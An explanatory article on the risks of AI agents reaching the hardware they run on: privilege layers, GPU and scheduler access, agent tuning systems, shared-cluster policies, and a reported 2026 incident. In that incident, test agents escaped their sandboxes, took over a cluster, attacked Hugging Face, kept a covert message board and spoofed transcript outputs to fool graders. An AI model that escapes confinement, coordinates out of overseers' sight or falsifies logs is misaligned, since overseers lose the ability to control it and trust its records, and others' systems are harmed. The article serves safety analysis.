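# Risks when AI agents can observe or control the hardware they run on

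## What does it mean for an AI agent to reach the hardware it runs on?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its text becomes actions on a computer. A program around the model, called the harness, sends it a task and reads the reply. If the reply contains a command, the harness has a computer run it, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent system more formally as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software"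 that equips it with tools.

Many agents write software by editing files, running commands and starting other programs. They do this on physical machines with processors, memory, power supplies and often graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Like a word processor, an agent usually runs on this hardware without observing or controlling it directly. But some agents can read the event counters inside a processor, change how much power a chip draws, or choose which jobs a group of machines will run. Developers depend on the same machines to confine agents and record what they did, so an agent that can alter the machine may also be able to alter its confinement or the record.

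### Three different machines

"The hardware it runs on" can refer to several machines. An agent's commands run on the tool host, while the model's outputs usually come from a separate machine called the inference server. If the model is still in training, a training cluster (a large group of connected machines) is adjusting it at the same time.

The tool host may be a developer's own laptop or a sandbox, which is a restricted environment for the agent's work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a presentation.

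An inference server holds more valuable data. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a design in which a program on the server's main processor (the CPU) handles users' text and the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and launches the heavy calculations on the GPU. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, a guide to protecting such servers, lists prompts, responses, weights and the model's working memory among the data that need protection. Whoever controls this machine can read the conversations that pass through it and can also copy the model if it has no special protection.

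Training clusters combine both kinds of work. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on an agent model called ROME, describes a system with separate workers for generating the model's outputs, running its sandboxes, scoring the results and updating the weights. It can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. All the GPUs first generate the agent's attempts at its tasks, then some switch to updating the weights and afterwards switch back. So the same chip can compute an agent's actions and, a little later, update the weights of the model that chose them.

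Root access (root is the administrator account on Linux, which most servers run) on the tool host does not give access to the other two. Only text needs to pass between the tool host and the model. In the hosted service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, the harness sends the sandbox a tool name and an input, and gets back a string of characters. Root on the tool host gives control over that machine's accounts, memory and devices. The inference server has its own accounts and operating system, and it receives the tool's output as more text for the model to read. An agent with root on its tool host therefore has much the same access to the inference server as any paying customer.

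That separation depends on how people build the system. Anthropic at first ran the harness, the session log and the model's generated code in one container, next to credentials that an attacker could have used to start new, unrestricted sessions. The company later moved the harness out and put the credentials beyond the sandbox's reach. If someone runs a downloadable model and its tools on one workstation, there is no separation, and root access includes access to the weights. Agents can also get past separation where it exists. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI exploited a series of flaws to get from their sandboxes to administrator control of the research cluster that supported them.

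### The layers of a server

On each of these machines, software runs at a privilege level, which determines the instructions, memory and devices it may use. The processor itself enforces the most basic levels. On common server processors these are called rings, with the core of the operating system in ring 0 and ordinary programs in ring 3. As a rule, software can read and change what is in the layers above it but gets only what the layer below offers.

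The chip is the lowest layer. Its manufacturer fixes the circuits, and software cannot change them. Software can, however, read and write certain registers, small storage cells that the manufacturer exposes. Some hold settings such as clock frequency and voltage. Others are performance counters, which count events such as executed instructions or cache misses (cases where data was not in the processor's fast local memory). Privileged software can change the settings and controls which other programs can read the counters.

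Firmware is software stored in a device that starts the device and runs it beneath the operating system. A server has firmware in its mainboard, disks, network card and GPU. Manufacturers commonly sign their firmware so that devices reject updates from anyone else, but a server's administrator can normally install a signed update.

Most servers also contain a management controller, a small separate computer on the mainboard. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, describes these controllers as trusted components that work separately from the operating system and allow remote control even when the server is shut down. An administrator can use the controller to cut and restore the server's power and read its logs (iTnews, *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*). NSA (2023) warned that an attacker with the same access could switch off the check that allows only approved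 software to start, or manipulate data on attached disks. Security software in the operating system runs at a higher level than the controller and may not detect these actions.

Many servers run a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual machines. Each virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Software inside one virtual machine normally cannot see the others, but the hypervisor can see them all. For customers, this means that without special hardware protection, the party that runs the host "can read anything in host memory", according to Cohere's *Security Model*, which covers a service for running AI models privately.

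The kernel is the core of an operating system. It manages memory, files and processor time, and it contains the device drivers, the code that operates hardware such as a GPU. A driver usually runs with the kernel's full authority, so a fault in one can expose the whole system. The root account is formally outside the kernel, but on an ordinary server a root user can load new drivers and so has nearly the same authority. Linux can divide root's authority into separate permissions, called capabilities, and give a program only the ones it needs.

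A container is an isolated set of processes that shares the host's kernel. From inside, it looks like a separate computer, and a program there may run as root, but the kernel withholds many of the capabilities that root would have outside. Containers start faster than virtual machines but generally isolate less well because they share the host's kernel. The process, a single running program, is at the top of the stack. It can read and write its own memory and any files its user's permissions allow. An agent's commands normally start at this level.

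Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that a coding agent in effect runs at ring 0. They mean that whatever the model outputs acts with the full authority of the person who started it, and that nothing inside the agent separates trusted instructions from text on a web page. This analogy can mislead, because the agent's processes still run at ring 3, and the agent has administrator rights only if that person does.

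### Observing and controlling

An agent with hardware access can observe the machine, by reading what it reports or leaks, or control it, by changing how it behaves. The hardware components that matter most for AI allow some of both.

A GPU is a separate processor with its own memory and firmware, and programs reach it through its driver. The driver supplies telemetry, which is data about the machine's own state, such as temperature, power draw and utilisation (how busy the chip is). It also accepts settings, such as clock frequency and power limits. A higher clock frequency makes a chip faster but needs more voltage and produces more heat, so administrators often cap the power a GPU may draw. Any user of the GPU can usually read the telemetry and settings, but changing the settings usually takes administrator rights.

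Performance counters record totals, but some monitoring modes can also record memory addresses and the contents of a running program's registers, which may include private data, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Perf events and tool security*. Linux therefore restricts monitoring. At the default level, which Sysctl Explorer's *perf_event_paranoid* gives as 2, an unprivileged program may monitor single processes but not the whole machine, and only while they execute outside the kernel. NVIDIA's driver goes further and closes the GPU's counters to ordinary users unless an administrator opens them. NVIDIA's help page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* traces this restriction to a 2018 paper on GPU side channels, which are unintended leaks of information through timing, power or some other physical effect.

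A cluster scheduler is software that works across machines, deciding which job runs on which machine, for how long and with what priority. *Let It Flow* describes one, a control component that creates sandboxes, decides which requests to admit and allocates the cluster's resources. A scheduler is not one of the layers in the stack, but authority over it can give more power than root on any single server. Someone allowed to start any kind of job on any machine can start one with access to that machine's files.

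*SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI systems by Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), sorts attackers into four levels of rising severity: remote use of the software, privileged software such as root or a hypervisor, "digital hardware access", and physical possession of the machine. It ranks reading performance counters at the third level, above root access. This makes sense for the survey's subject, which includes rival cloud tenants who want to steal a model through side channels. The ranking fits agents less well, because root on a physical server usually includes access to the counters, and a program can often read some telemetry without special rights. For agents too, though, reading can do harm by itself, and restrictions on changing a machine don't prevent most reading.

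The two kinds also combine. A program that places a heavy load on a chip raises the chip's temperature and power draw without changing any settings, and another program may be able to measure the rise. If both programs do this on purpose, they have a covert channel, which is a hidden way to send messages through something not meant for communication.

### How an agent comes to have access, and why it uses it

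The simplest way for an agent to reach its hardware is through a permission that someone gives it for its work. That permission may also allow other things. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI describes a shared credential that its agents had for installing software packages. Some agents used it to leave notes for one another, without exploiting any flaw.

A misconfiguration can also give an agent access that nobody intended. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported two such gaps at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data: one of its clusters had no rule against highly privileged jobs, and a storage driver's role allowed it to create jobs across the whole cluster. Neither was a bug in the software. The remaining route is through a flaw, where the software fails to enforce a limit that its makers intended. Agents at OpenAI used a publicly known weakness in the Linux kernel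 to gain root on the machine running their container.

The remedy depends on how the agent got access. Administrators can withdraw a grant or correct a configuration once they know about it. If the access comes through a flaw that nobody has found yet, they can rely only on the next layer of defence.

An agent might raise a GPU's power limit against the operator's wishes for different reasons. It may have misread a request to make a program faster. It may have read a web page containing a planted instruction, which let an outsider in effect steer it. Security researchers call this hijacking, and they call the planted text a prompt injection. Or the agent may have understood the rule and, without any outside interference, broken it to finish sooner. NIST distinguishes between the last two cases. Its list of risks has separate entries for attacks on a model through hostile data, backdoors built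 into a model, and models that nobody has compromised but that still threaten security, for instance by pursuing the wrong objective.

The security literature gives less attention to agents' mistakes, though they call for some of the same safeguards. The sandboxes in *Let It Flow* each hold one task, so other tasks on the machine keep running when an agent crashes or damages its files. This contains the damage but may not remove every trace of it. Simha Sethumadhavan, a computer scientist at Columbia University, points out in Computer Architecture Today that an agent acts on a guess about what its user wants, and that a wrong guess leaves residue even after the agent corrects itself. Stale files are easy to find, but it is harder to detect traces in the timing of network requests or deeper in the hardware. Sethumadhavan expects each company in the chain to argue that another company should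 clean up these traces.

None of these motives is visible at the level of the machine, where the kernel receives a request from a process and checks the process's permissions. *ClawLess* (2026), a security design for agents, therefore does not distinguish between motives. It assumes that an agent can mount sophisticated attacks and that somebody will eventually lure it into doing so. These assumptions are too pessimistic about most agents, but they let engineers design defenses without having to judge an agent's intentions correctly.

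The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. *ClawLess* excludes the agent and its software stack inside the container, so its security claim has to rest on what lies outside. Many agent products rely on much weaker protections. Pirch and colleagues examined four personal-assistant agents, and in every one the code that controlled access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming messages. Li and colleagues compared coding agents with a textbook list of 116 operating-system mechanisms and found that 65 were missing, most of them protections, and only 11 carried over intact. They also tested rules written into the prompt against the classic requirements for a component that checks access, which are that nobody can bypass it, nobody can tamper with it, and its correctness can be verified.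 The rules met none of these requirements.

The choice of trusted computing base depends on who needs protection from whom. A customer who rents a server may want to keep the server's owner out. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area that keeps code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operator. It is used with attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of the firmware and software it is running. In the arrangement NVIDIA describes, a separate service releases the key to an encrypted model only after this report passes inspection. Trusting the report still requires trusting the chip and its maker.

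### A coding agent on a shared GPU server

In this example, a coding agent works in an ordinary container on a Linux server that several teams in a company share. The container has access to one GPU, which another team's container also uses. The agent is root inside its container, and the operator has added no special permissions. The model runs elsewhere, on a provider's inference servers. Details vary with the software and its version, but under common default settings the agent's reach is roughly as follows.

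| Part of the system | What the agent can see | What the agent can change |
|---|---|---|
| Its own files and processes | Everything | Everything |
| The server's CPU and memory | Processor model, number of cores, total memory, overall load | Only the load, up to any limit the operator has set |
| Other teams' containers | Neither their files nor their processes | Nothing directly |
| CPU performance counters | Nothing, or its own programs only, depending on the container software | No settings that affect the whole machine |
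| GPU telemetry | Temperature, power draw and utilisation for the whole GPU, the other team's work included | The readings, indirectly, through its own load |
| GPU performance counters | Nothing | Nothing |
| Clock frequency and power limits | Current values | Nothing |
| Drivers and firmware | Some version numbers | Nothing |
| Management controller | Nothing, unless the operator left it reachable over the network | Nothing without its credentials |
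| Cluster scheduler | Usually its own allocation | Nothing, unless it holds a credential with rights to start jobs |
| Inference servers and model weights | Only the text that passes back and forth | Nothing |

By default, then, the agent observes a fair amount and controls very little outside its container. One ordinary request can change this. Suppose the team wants the agent to speed up the company's GPU programs, which requires access to the GPU's performance counters. To provide that access in a container, NVIDIA lets the team either open the counters on the host or start the container with a broad administrative permission. That permission covers much more than counters, so a team that only meant to let the agent observe has also given it a good deal of control. The Linux kernel documentation discourages using the broad permission for monitoring and recommends a narrower one made for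 that purpose, which recent NVIDIA drivers also accept. The newest drivers divide access to the counters more finely still, although a grant applies to every GPU the user can already reach rather than to a chosen one.

This access creates three threats. An agent that can write to the layers where logs and measurements originate could falsify the evidence people use to check on it. Agents that share a machine could use its timing, power or load to exchange messages that people reading the agents' text would miss. And an agent that controls a scheduler or an unmonitored GPU could use computing resources for its own work without permission.

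## Why are agents given access to schedulers, power settings and drivers?

Companies and researchers grant much of this access on purpose, because tuning a computer to its workload saves money and few people can do it well. Meta's paper *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that writes low-level code for the company. According to the paper, Meta makes hundreds of trillions of advertising predictions a day, and even marginal gains in such code save it millions of dollars.

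Some agents write code that people test before installing, while others change settings on a machine as it runs. This difference usually affects the risk more than whether the agent works on a chip, a driver or a scheduler.

### Code that people test before installing it

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent that Google has used on its own data centres. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how Gemini models propose programs, automated tests run and score them, and the best programs feed into the next round of proposals. The method suits any problem where a computer can measure success.

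One such problem is deciding where to run jobs. Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, wastes capacity when a machine has run out of memory but still has idle processors, because no further job fits. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for ranking machines. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + c/m + m/c)

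and Borg favours machines with higher scores. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The sum of the two ratios is smallest when c and m are equal, so the formula also favours machines where the job would use up processors and memory at the same rate. A machine where the job would take a tenth of each scores −2.2. One where it would take 5% of the processor capacity and 40% of the memory scores about −8.6.

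Google's engineers tested the formula in a simulator, checked it on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and then installed it across the fleet. By May 2025 it had been in use for over a year, and it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve never controlled Borg, and the formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job. A bad formula would waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine without enough memory.

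AlphaEvolve also worked on the kernels used to train Gemini. A kernel here is a small program that performs one calculation on a GPU or similar chip, not the kernel of an operating system. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made an important kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, calculate from these two figures that the kernel accounts for only about 5% of training time. Small gains can still be worthwhile. Their survey also covers OptiCo, a group of agents that configures training jobs. For at most $0.26 in model calls, OptiCo found a configuration that raised throughput by 2%, which its developers estimate would save about 1,280 GPU-hours over a full training run.

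The agent has also influenced the design of the hardware itself. It proposed removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's own AI chip, and TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. The gain was modest, since Google's other design tools found the same simplification independently. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers regularly used the agent to design TPUs and that one of its circuits had gone into the next generation of chips. The agent had also found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve to other companies to use in the same way. The customer supplies a starting program and a way to score it, the agent improves the program, and the customer deploys the result.

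Meta has a different reason for using an agent to write kernels. It runs models on NVIDIA chips, AMD chips and chips of its own design, and each needs its own version of every kernel. Writing one version takes an expert two to eight weeks. One missing kernel can force Meta to run part of a model on separate machines, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of delay to a service that has to answer in under 100 milliseconds. *KernelEvolve* reports that the agent cuts development time to hours and that Meta uses its kernels in production. It also reports that the kernels run up to 17 times faster than baselines in PyTorch, a common AI programming framework, though the largest speedup partly reflects how much room for improvement the baseline left.

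Agents write better kernels when they can make repeated attempts and see how each one performs. In results collected by Shen and colleagues, a version of GPT-5 trained for this work beat an optimising compiler on 21.8% of tasks in a single attempt, while an agent built around the same model beat it on 72.9%. Extra measurements help less reliably. On the KernelBench benchmark, adding a timing profile to the feedback raised DeepSeek-R1's rate of correct and faster kernels from 62% to 72% at the middle level of difficulty, but cut Llama-70B's rate from 8% to 2% at the hardest level. These models are old now, but a team considering giving an agent access to its GPU counters could first check whether the agent uses them. It should also check that the speedups are real, since some agents have raised their scores by exploiting flaws in the benchmark.

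### Schedulers that agents write for Linux

Each Linux machine also has its own scheduler, which decides which program a processor core runs next. The default scheduler has to serve every kind of workload, so a specialised one can often do better. Recent versions of Linux let an administrator load a custom scheduler without restarting the machine. The custom scheduler runs inside the kernel, as a driver does, but Linux first checks its code for unsafe memory access and endless loops. Linux can also remove a scheduler that leaves programs stalled.

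In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) first gave a general coding agent full permissions and asked it to write a simple scheduler. One of three attempts succeeded, after 33 minutes and $6 of model use, while an expert would have needed about five minutes. The agent needed root access and could have crashed the machine while testing.

SchedCP is a set of tools that lets an agent choose, configure and write schedulers without root. The agent submits its scheduler to a verifier, which checks for flaws such as programs never getting a turn to run, then tests the scheduler in a small virtual machine. If it passes, the verifier allows a limited trial on the real system, which automatically restores the old scheduler if performance drops. None of these steps requires human approval. With SchedCP, an agent made a large compilation job run 1.79 times as fast by choosing and configuring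 an existing scheduler. It also wrote new schedulers for batches of jobs, which reduced delays by 20%. Each new scheduler took 2.5 minutes and cost $0.45 to produce. The agent was cheaper and quicker than the earlier agent with full permissions, but it also had better tools. The tests covered only two machines.

In *MorphSched*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested generated schedulers more widely, on 120 combinations of machine, workload and competing load. The schedulers, whose code nobody edited by hand, beat the Linux default by 26.5% on average. The paper warns that a model told only to speed up one program may do so by starving the others, so MorphSched rejects any scheduler that slows background work too much. In one example, the background program had to keep at least 85% of its normal performance.

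Most of this is still research. Of the systems Shen and colleagues surveyed that use language models to arrange AI workloads on clusters, only AlphaEvolve was reported to be in production use.

### Acting on a running machine

Operators may want an AI to control equipment directly because it saves staff the work of carrying out its recommendations. Google's data-centre cooling is an example from before language-model agents existed. In 2016 DeepMind's neural networks recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and a trial at one data centre cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. But staff found the recommendations too much work to carry out by hand. By 2018 the system was operating the controls itself at several data centres and saving around 30% on average. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose new settings. A local control system checked these against safety limits,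 and staff could take back control at any time.

*TuxBot* (Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to Linux. While applications run, language models adjust up to 41 settings, including processor frequency limits, idle states and the length of each program's turn on the processor. A fast model can propose a change after each five-second measurement, and a slower one periodically revises the strategy. Across 13 workloads, TuxBot improved performance by 72.5% over the default settings, at a cost of about $0.20 per session. The best conventional tuner in the comparison made performance 31.9% worse than the defaults. It treated the settings as unrelated numbers and repeatedly tried nonsensical combinations, such as a minimum processor frequency above the maximum.

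TuxBot's models change the machine's settings only through a separate program, the validator. It accepts changes only to approved settings, checks the values, applies them and restores the original settings when the session ends. During a database test, an agent given a terminal instead switched off processor cores and rewrote disk settings. The researchers ran one application at a time, so the results provide little evidence about servers that several teams share.

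GPU power settings offer similar savings. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, cites an experiment in which a power cap cut a language model's energy use by 22–24% and its performance by only 5–8%. But the best setting depends on the load. *KAIROS* (2026) reports that lowering a GPU's clock frequency from 1,680 to 900 MHz saved about 30% of the energy with little loss of speed. Below 900 MHz, energy use rose sharply because requests arrived faster than the GPU could finish them. The unfinished work outgrew the GPU's memory, and the chip had to repeat calculations. A controller that adjusts the setting to the load could avoid this better than a fixed cap, which is a reason to automate the setting. However, Shen and colleagues found no work that used language models to cap the power of AI training or serving jobs.

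The engineers who reviewed AlphaEvolve's circuit had one fixed design to examine and could take their time. The agent needed no access to a running chip, and the engineers had a chance to catch any mistake before it did harm. An agent that tunes a running system has to be approved before anyone knows what changes it will make. Its mistakes take effect within seconds, and they are reviewed only by checks that engineers wrote in advance. An agent that redesigns a processor may therefore have less power over any running computer than one that adjusts a scheduler's time slices from a terminal with root access.

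Automated testing of finished code, as in SchedCP, falls between human review and live control. The tests examine a fixed program, but only for faults that somebody anticipated. Human reviewers can also miss errors, and a missed error can reach a whole fleet at once. If the error is in a chip's circuits, no software update can change them.

### Agents as performance engineers

A validator like TuxBot's works because engineers can list the useful settings beforehand. Such a list is harder to write for a performance engineer, whose job is to find out why a live system is slow. The engineer forms a hypothesis, runs a tool to test it, interprets the result and starts again, often writing new tools along the way. Employers usually give these engineers administrator rights on production machines and trust them not to misuse that access.

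*Towards Safe Agentic AI Performance Engineering* (Williams, Craun and colleagues at Virginia Tech and IBM, 2025) examines whether an agent could do a performance engineer's job. It sets two requirements, safety and liveness. Safety means the engineer must not crash the system, slow it down or steal the data that administrator rights expose. Liveness means the engineer must keep making progress. An agent fails at this if it cannot exit a stuck tool, acts on false assumptions or repeats the same experiment.

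In one test, GPT-4o diagnosed a slowdown on a laptop running a deliberately slow logging program, which forced the disk to save every small piece of data before continuing. A person copied the model's commands into a terminal and pasted the output back. The model first ruled out an overloaded machine, then traced the delay to disk activity and identified the program responsible. It wrongly suspected slow reads, dropped the idea when it found no reads, and then measured delays of two to four seconds in the forced saves. It recommended saving data in batches. Six of its eight diagnostic steps required root access.

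Williams and colleagues conclude that current agents "have the training, but lack the trust" to do this work. A single test on a problem adapted from a public workshop is weak evidence of skill, though models have improved a lot since GPT-4o. The number of steps that needed root access is more informative, because it depends mostly on the tools. A more capable model would still need root to run them on an ordinary Linux machine.

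The paper proposes four safeguards. Sandboxes and code checks should prevent harm, although Williams and colleagues note that malicious code can still get past the checks Linux makes before loading it into the kernel. Monitoring should record the agent's actions and show it their effects. Tools should have time limits and a way to undo changes, which human engineers often handle from experience. Notes and reminders should keep the agent on its task. Monitoring deters agents less than it deters engineers, because an agent does not risk dismissal or prosecution if the logs show it damaged a system on purpose.

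### The rules of shared computing centres

University computing centres have to decide how much of this access to allow agents on machines that thousands of researchers may share. People connect to a login node to edit files and prepare their work, and a cluster scheduler such as Slurm then runs the heavy calculations on other nodes. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy requires a person to approve an agent's actions. *Acceptable Use & Etiquette*, from Purdue's research computing centre (RCAC), mostly applies the existing rules for human users and holds users accountable for everything their agents do.

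| What the agent does | University of Arizona | Purdue RCAC |
|---|---|---|
| Runs commands | Only after the user reviews and approves them | Allowed, but the user must confirm destructive or irreversible ones |
| Submits jobs | Only with the user's explicit approval | Allowed through Slurm, with a time limit |
| Repeats a cycle of work unattended | Prohibited | No general ban |
| Starts further agents | Prohibited | No specific rule |
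| Does heavy work on a login node | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Both centres tell users to keep passwords and keys out of an agent's prompts, and staff at both may stop an agent that causes trouble.

Arizona's rules still allow an agent to write code or diagnose a fault with a researcher present. They rule out the kind of search that made AlphaEvolve useful for kernels, in which automated experiments ran for days. At Purdue, a researcher could run a similar search overnight as a series of time-limited jobs, with some waiting in the queue. This increases the risk that an agent will misjudge its task while nobody is watching, though the time limits restrict how long any one job can run.

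Arizona's approach also depends on people reading what they approve. Purdue warns that an agent can issue commands faster than its user can read them. Reading each command therefore slows the agent to human speed. If a hurried user approves commands unread, the agent still has to wait for approval, but much of the protection is lost. Neither policy includes an estimate of how much research time its rules take up or how many incidents they prevent. The difference between the two policies hardly matters for tuning power limits or loading new schedulers, because this work requires root access, which ordinary accounts on shared clusters do not normally have.

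## Has an AI agent taken control of the machines it ran on?

Yes, agents have taken control of the operating system and the cluster scheduler, but not the firmware or the hardware settings. On 19 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing gained administrator rights over a cluster that supported the company's sandboxes. Earlier that month, agents in the same series of tests had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking computer systems without authorisation.

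Most of the public detail comes from OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), both published on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt wrote their review after six days on OpenAI's premises, and it covers 26 June to 13 July. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI is the main source for the events of 19 July, and it had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validate its key findings.

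### The test

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some for several days. About 95% of those in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work to measure the most the models could do.

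Each agent had its own container inside a virtual machine, with no direct route to the internet and no approved way to contact other agents. But it could install software from Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI hosted internally. All the agents used this service, which could reach the internet.

### Four layers

The agents compromised the package service first. By 26 May, agents in training runs had found a way to reach the internet through it. A month later, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service and were soon running their own code on it. Their activity brought it down on 4 July. OpenAI blocked the flaw that had given them those rights, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day through a different flaw. On 13 July they regained administrator rights. According to Willison (2026),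 JFrog's release notes for a repaired version list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

Administrator rights over a package service don't amount to control of a machine, but other machines trust what the service sends them. Agents replaced one trusted item in the service's store with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine later ran that version.

The second layer was the virtual machine around an agent's container. On 9 July one agent gained root there, and a second did so independently that night. The second agent then tried to reach the internet directly but failed, because OpenAI enforced its network rules where root in the virtual machine could not change them. It reached the internet through the package service instead.

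The third was a worker node, one of the machines that run a cluster's containers. On 19 July, agents that could already run code inside the package service gained root on the node running it. That node served the sandboxes, but the sandboxes may not have run on it.

The last was the cluster itself, which OpenAI managed with Kubernetes, a widely used container scheduler. In a separate test that day, agents built on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used it to become administrators of the service, then gained administrator rights over the cluster and started a job with access to a host machine's files. Agents also read 956 stored secrets that day, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that they used these credentials to interfere with the monitoring.

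Because a second model was involved, the takeover is harder to blame on one badly trained prototype. OpenAI says the second model came from the same family as Astra, its next release, but had different post-training, the stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI says the takeover of its own cluster played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet. Over the next three days agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained root on at least one node and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

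Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had connected the attack with OpenAI. The company had detected the intrusion with AI-assisted monitoring and found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. When its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff switched to an open-weight model on the company's own servers.

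### The message board

The agents could build on one another's work because they had turned the package service into a message board. The first known note dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked others to upload a file it was missing. The rebuild in July erased the early messages. On 8 July an agent that went by PHASEONE10841 set up what became the main board. It later used the board to ask for help after concluding that its task was impossible. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

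The agents divided up the work. A successor to PHASEONE10841, with the same task and a much larger budget, sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents posted HOLD or VETO to stop others from interfering with shared tools. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents began using cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. OpenAI's system shut an agent down once it had submitted its answer, so it could not observe how the scoring worked and then use what it learned. But agents on the board that were nearly out of budget could leave behind a script to report on the scorer to the others. One of these scripts sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

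The agents often coordinated poorly, though. They overwrote each other's work and confidently predicted system resets that never came. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent could not have reached alone, but they found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was. It was also one of the two models in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

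The board was ordinary storage that every agent could write to, and it did not depend on any physical effect of the hardware. Apart from the files, most of the messages were in abbreviated English. OpenAI staff could have read the board at any time, and some had noticed it by late May.

### Tampering with transcripts

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts, but the agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check theirs and reject a flag they had not earned. So they didn't simply submit the flags. Much of what followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get past the check they expected.

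One approach was to falsify the transcript. Root access in the virtual machine gave agents control over the software that ran their commands and returned the results. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had made this software return false results. All the cases they found were small tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The preparations for the forgery stayed visible in the transcript, and the reviewers found no agent that had changed an earlier entry, although many tried.

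OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that models tried to tamper with their outputs and logs, but says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The reviewers, however, say agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right if the graders and monitors read a different record from those transcripts. It's also possible that the log was not altered and accurately recorded a false result from a machine the agent controlled. Either way, someone who relied on the log to learn what the agent had done would be misled.

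According to both accounts, the agents were mainly trying to fool automated graders and showed little interest in deceiving people. The reviewers could not rule out subtler forgeries. The period they reviewed also ended six days before agents took over the cluster, and the takeover may have given the agents new ways to alter records.

### Warnings and response

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed and failed to act on multiple warning signs.

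| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert for network scanning inside the research environment | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | An outage, then signs that someone had administrator control of the package service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July |
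| 19 July | An alert for unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack | Told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation completely |
| 25 July | – | Stopped all training and use of the research model |

The hardest decision to understand came on 27 June, when the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, even though the responders had already worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board eight days later. It doesn't explain the staff's thinking, but the traffic may have seemed harmless because a test of hacking skill naturally produces traffic that looks like hacking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers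 Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the technical report for containing essentially no reasoning from either models or employees.

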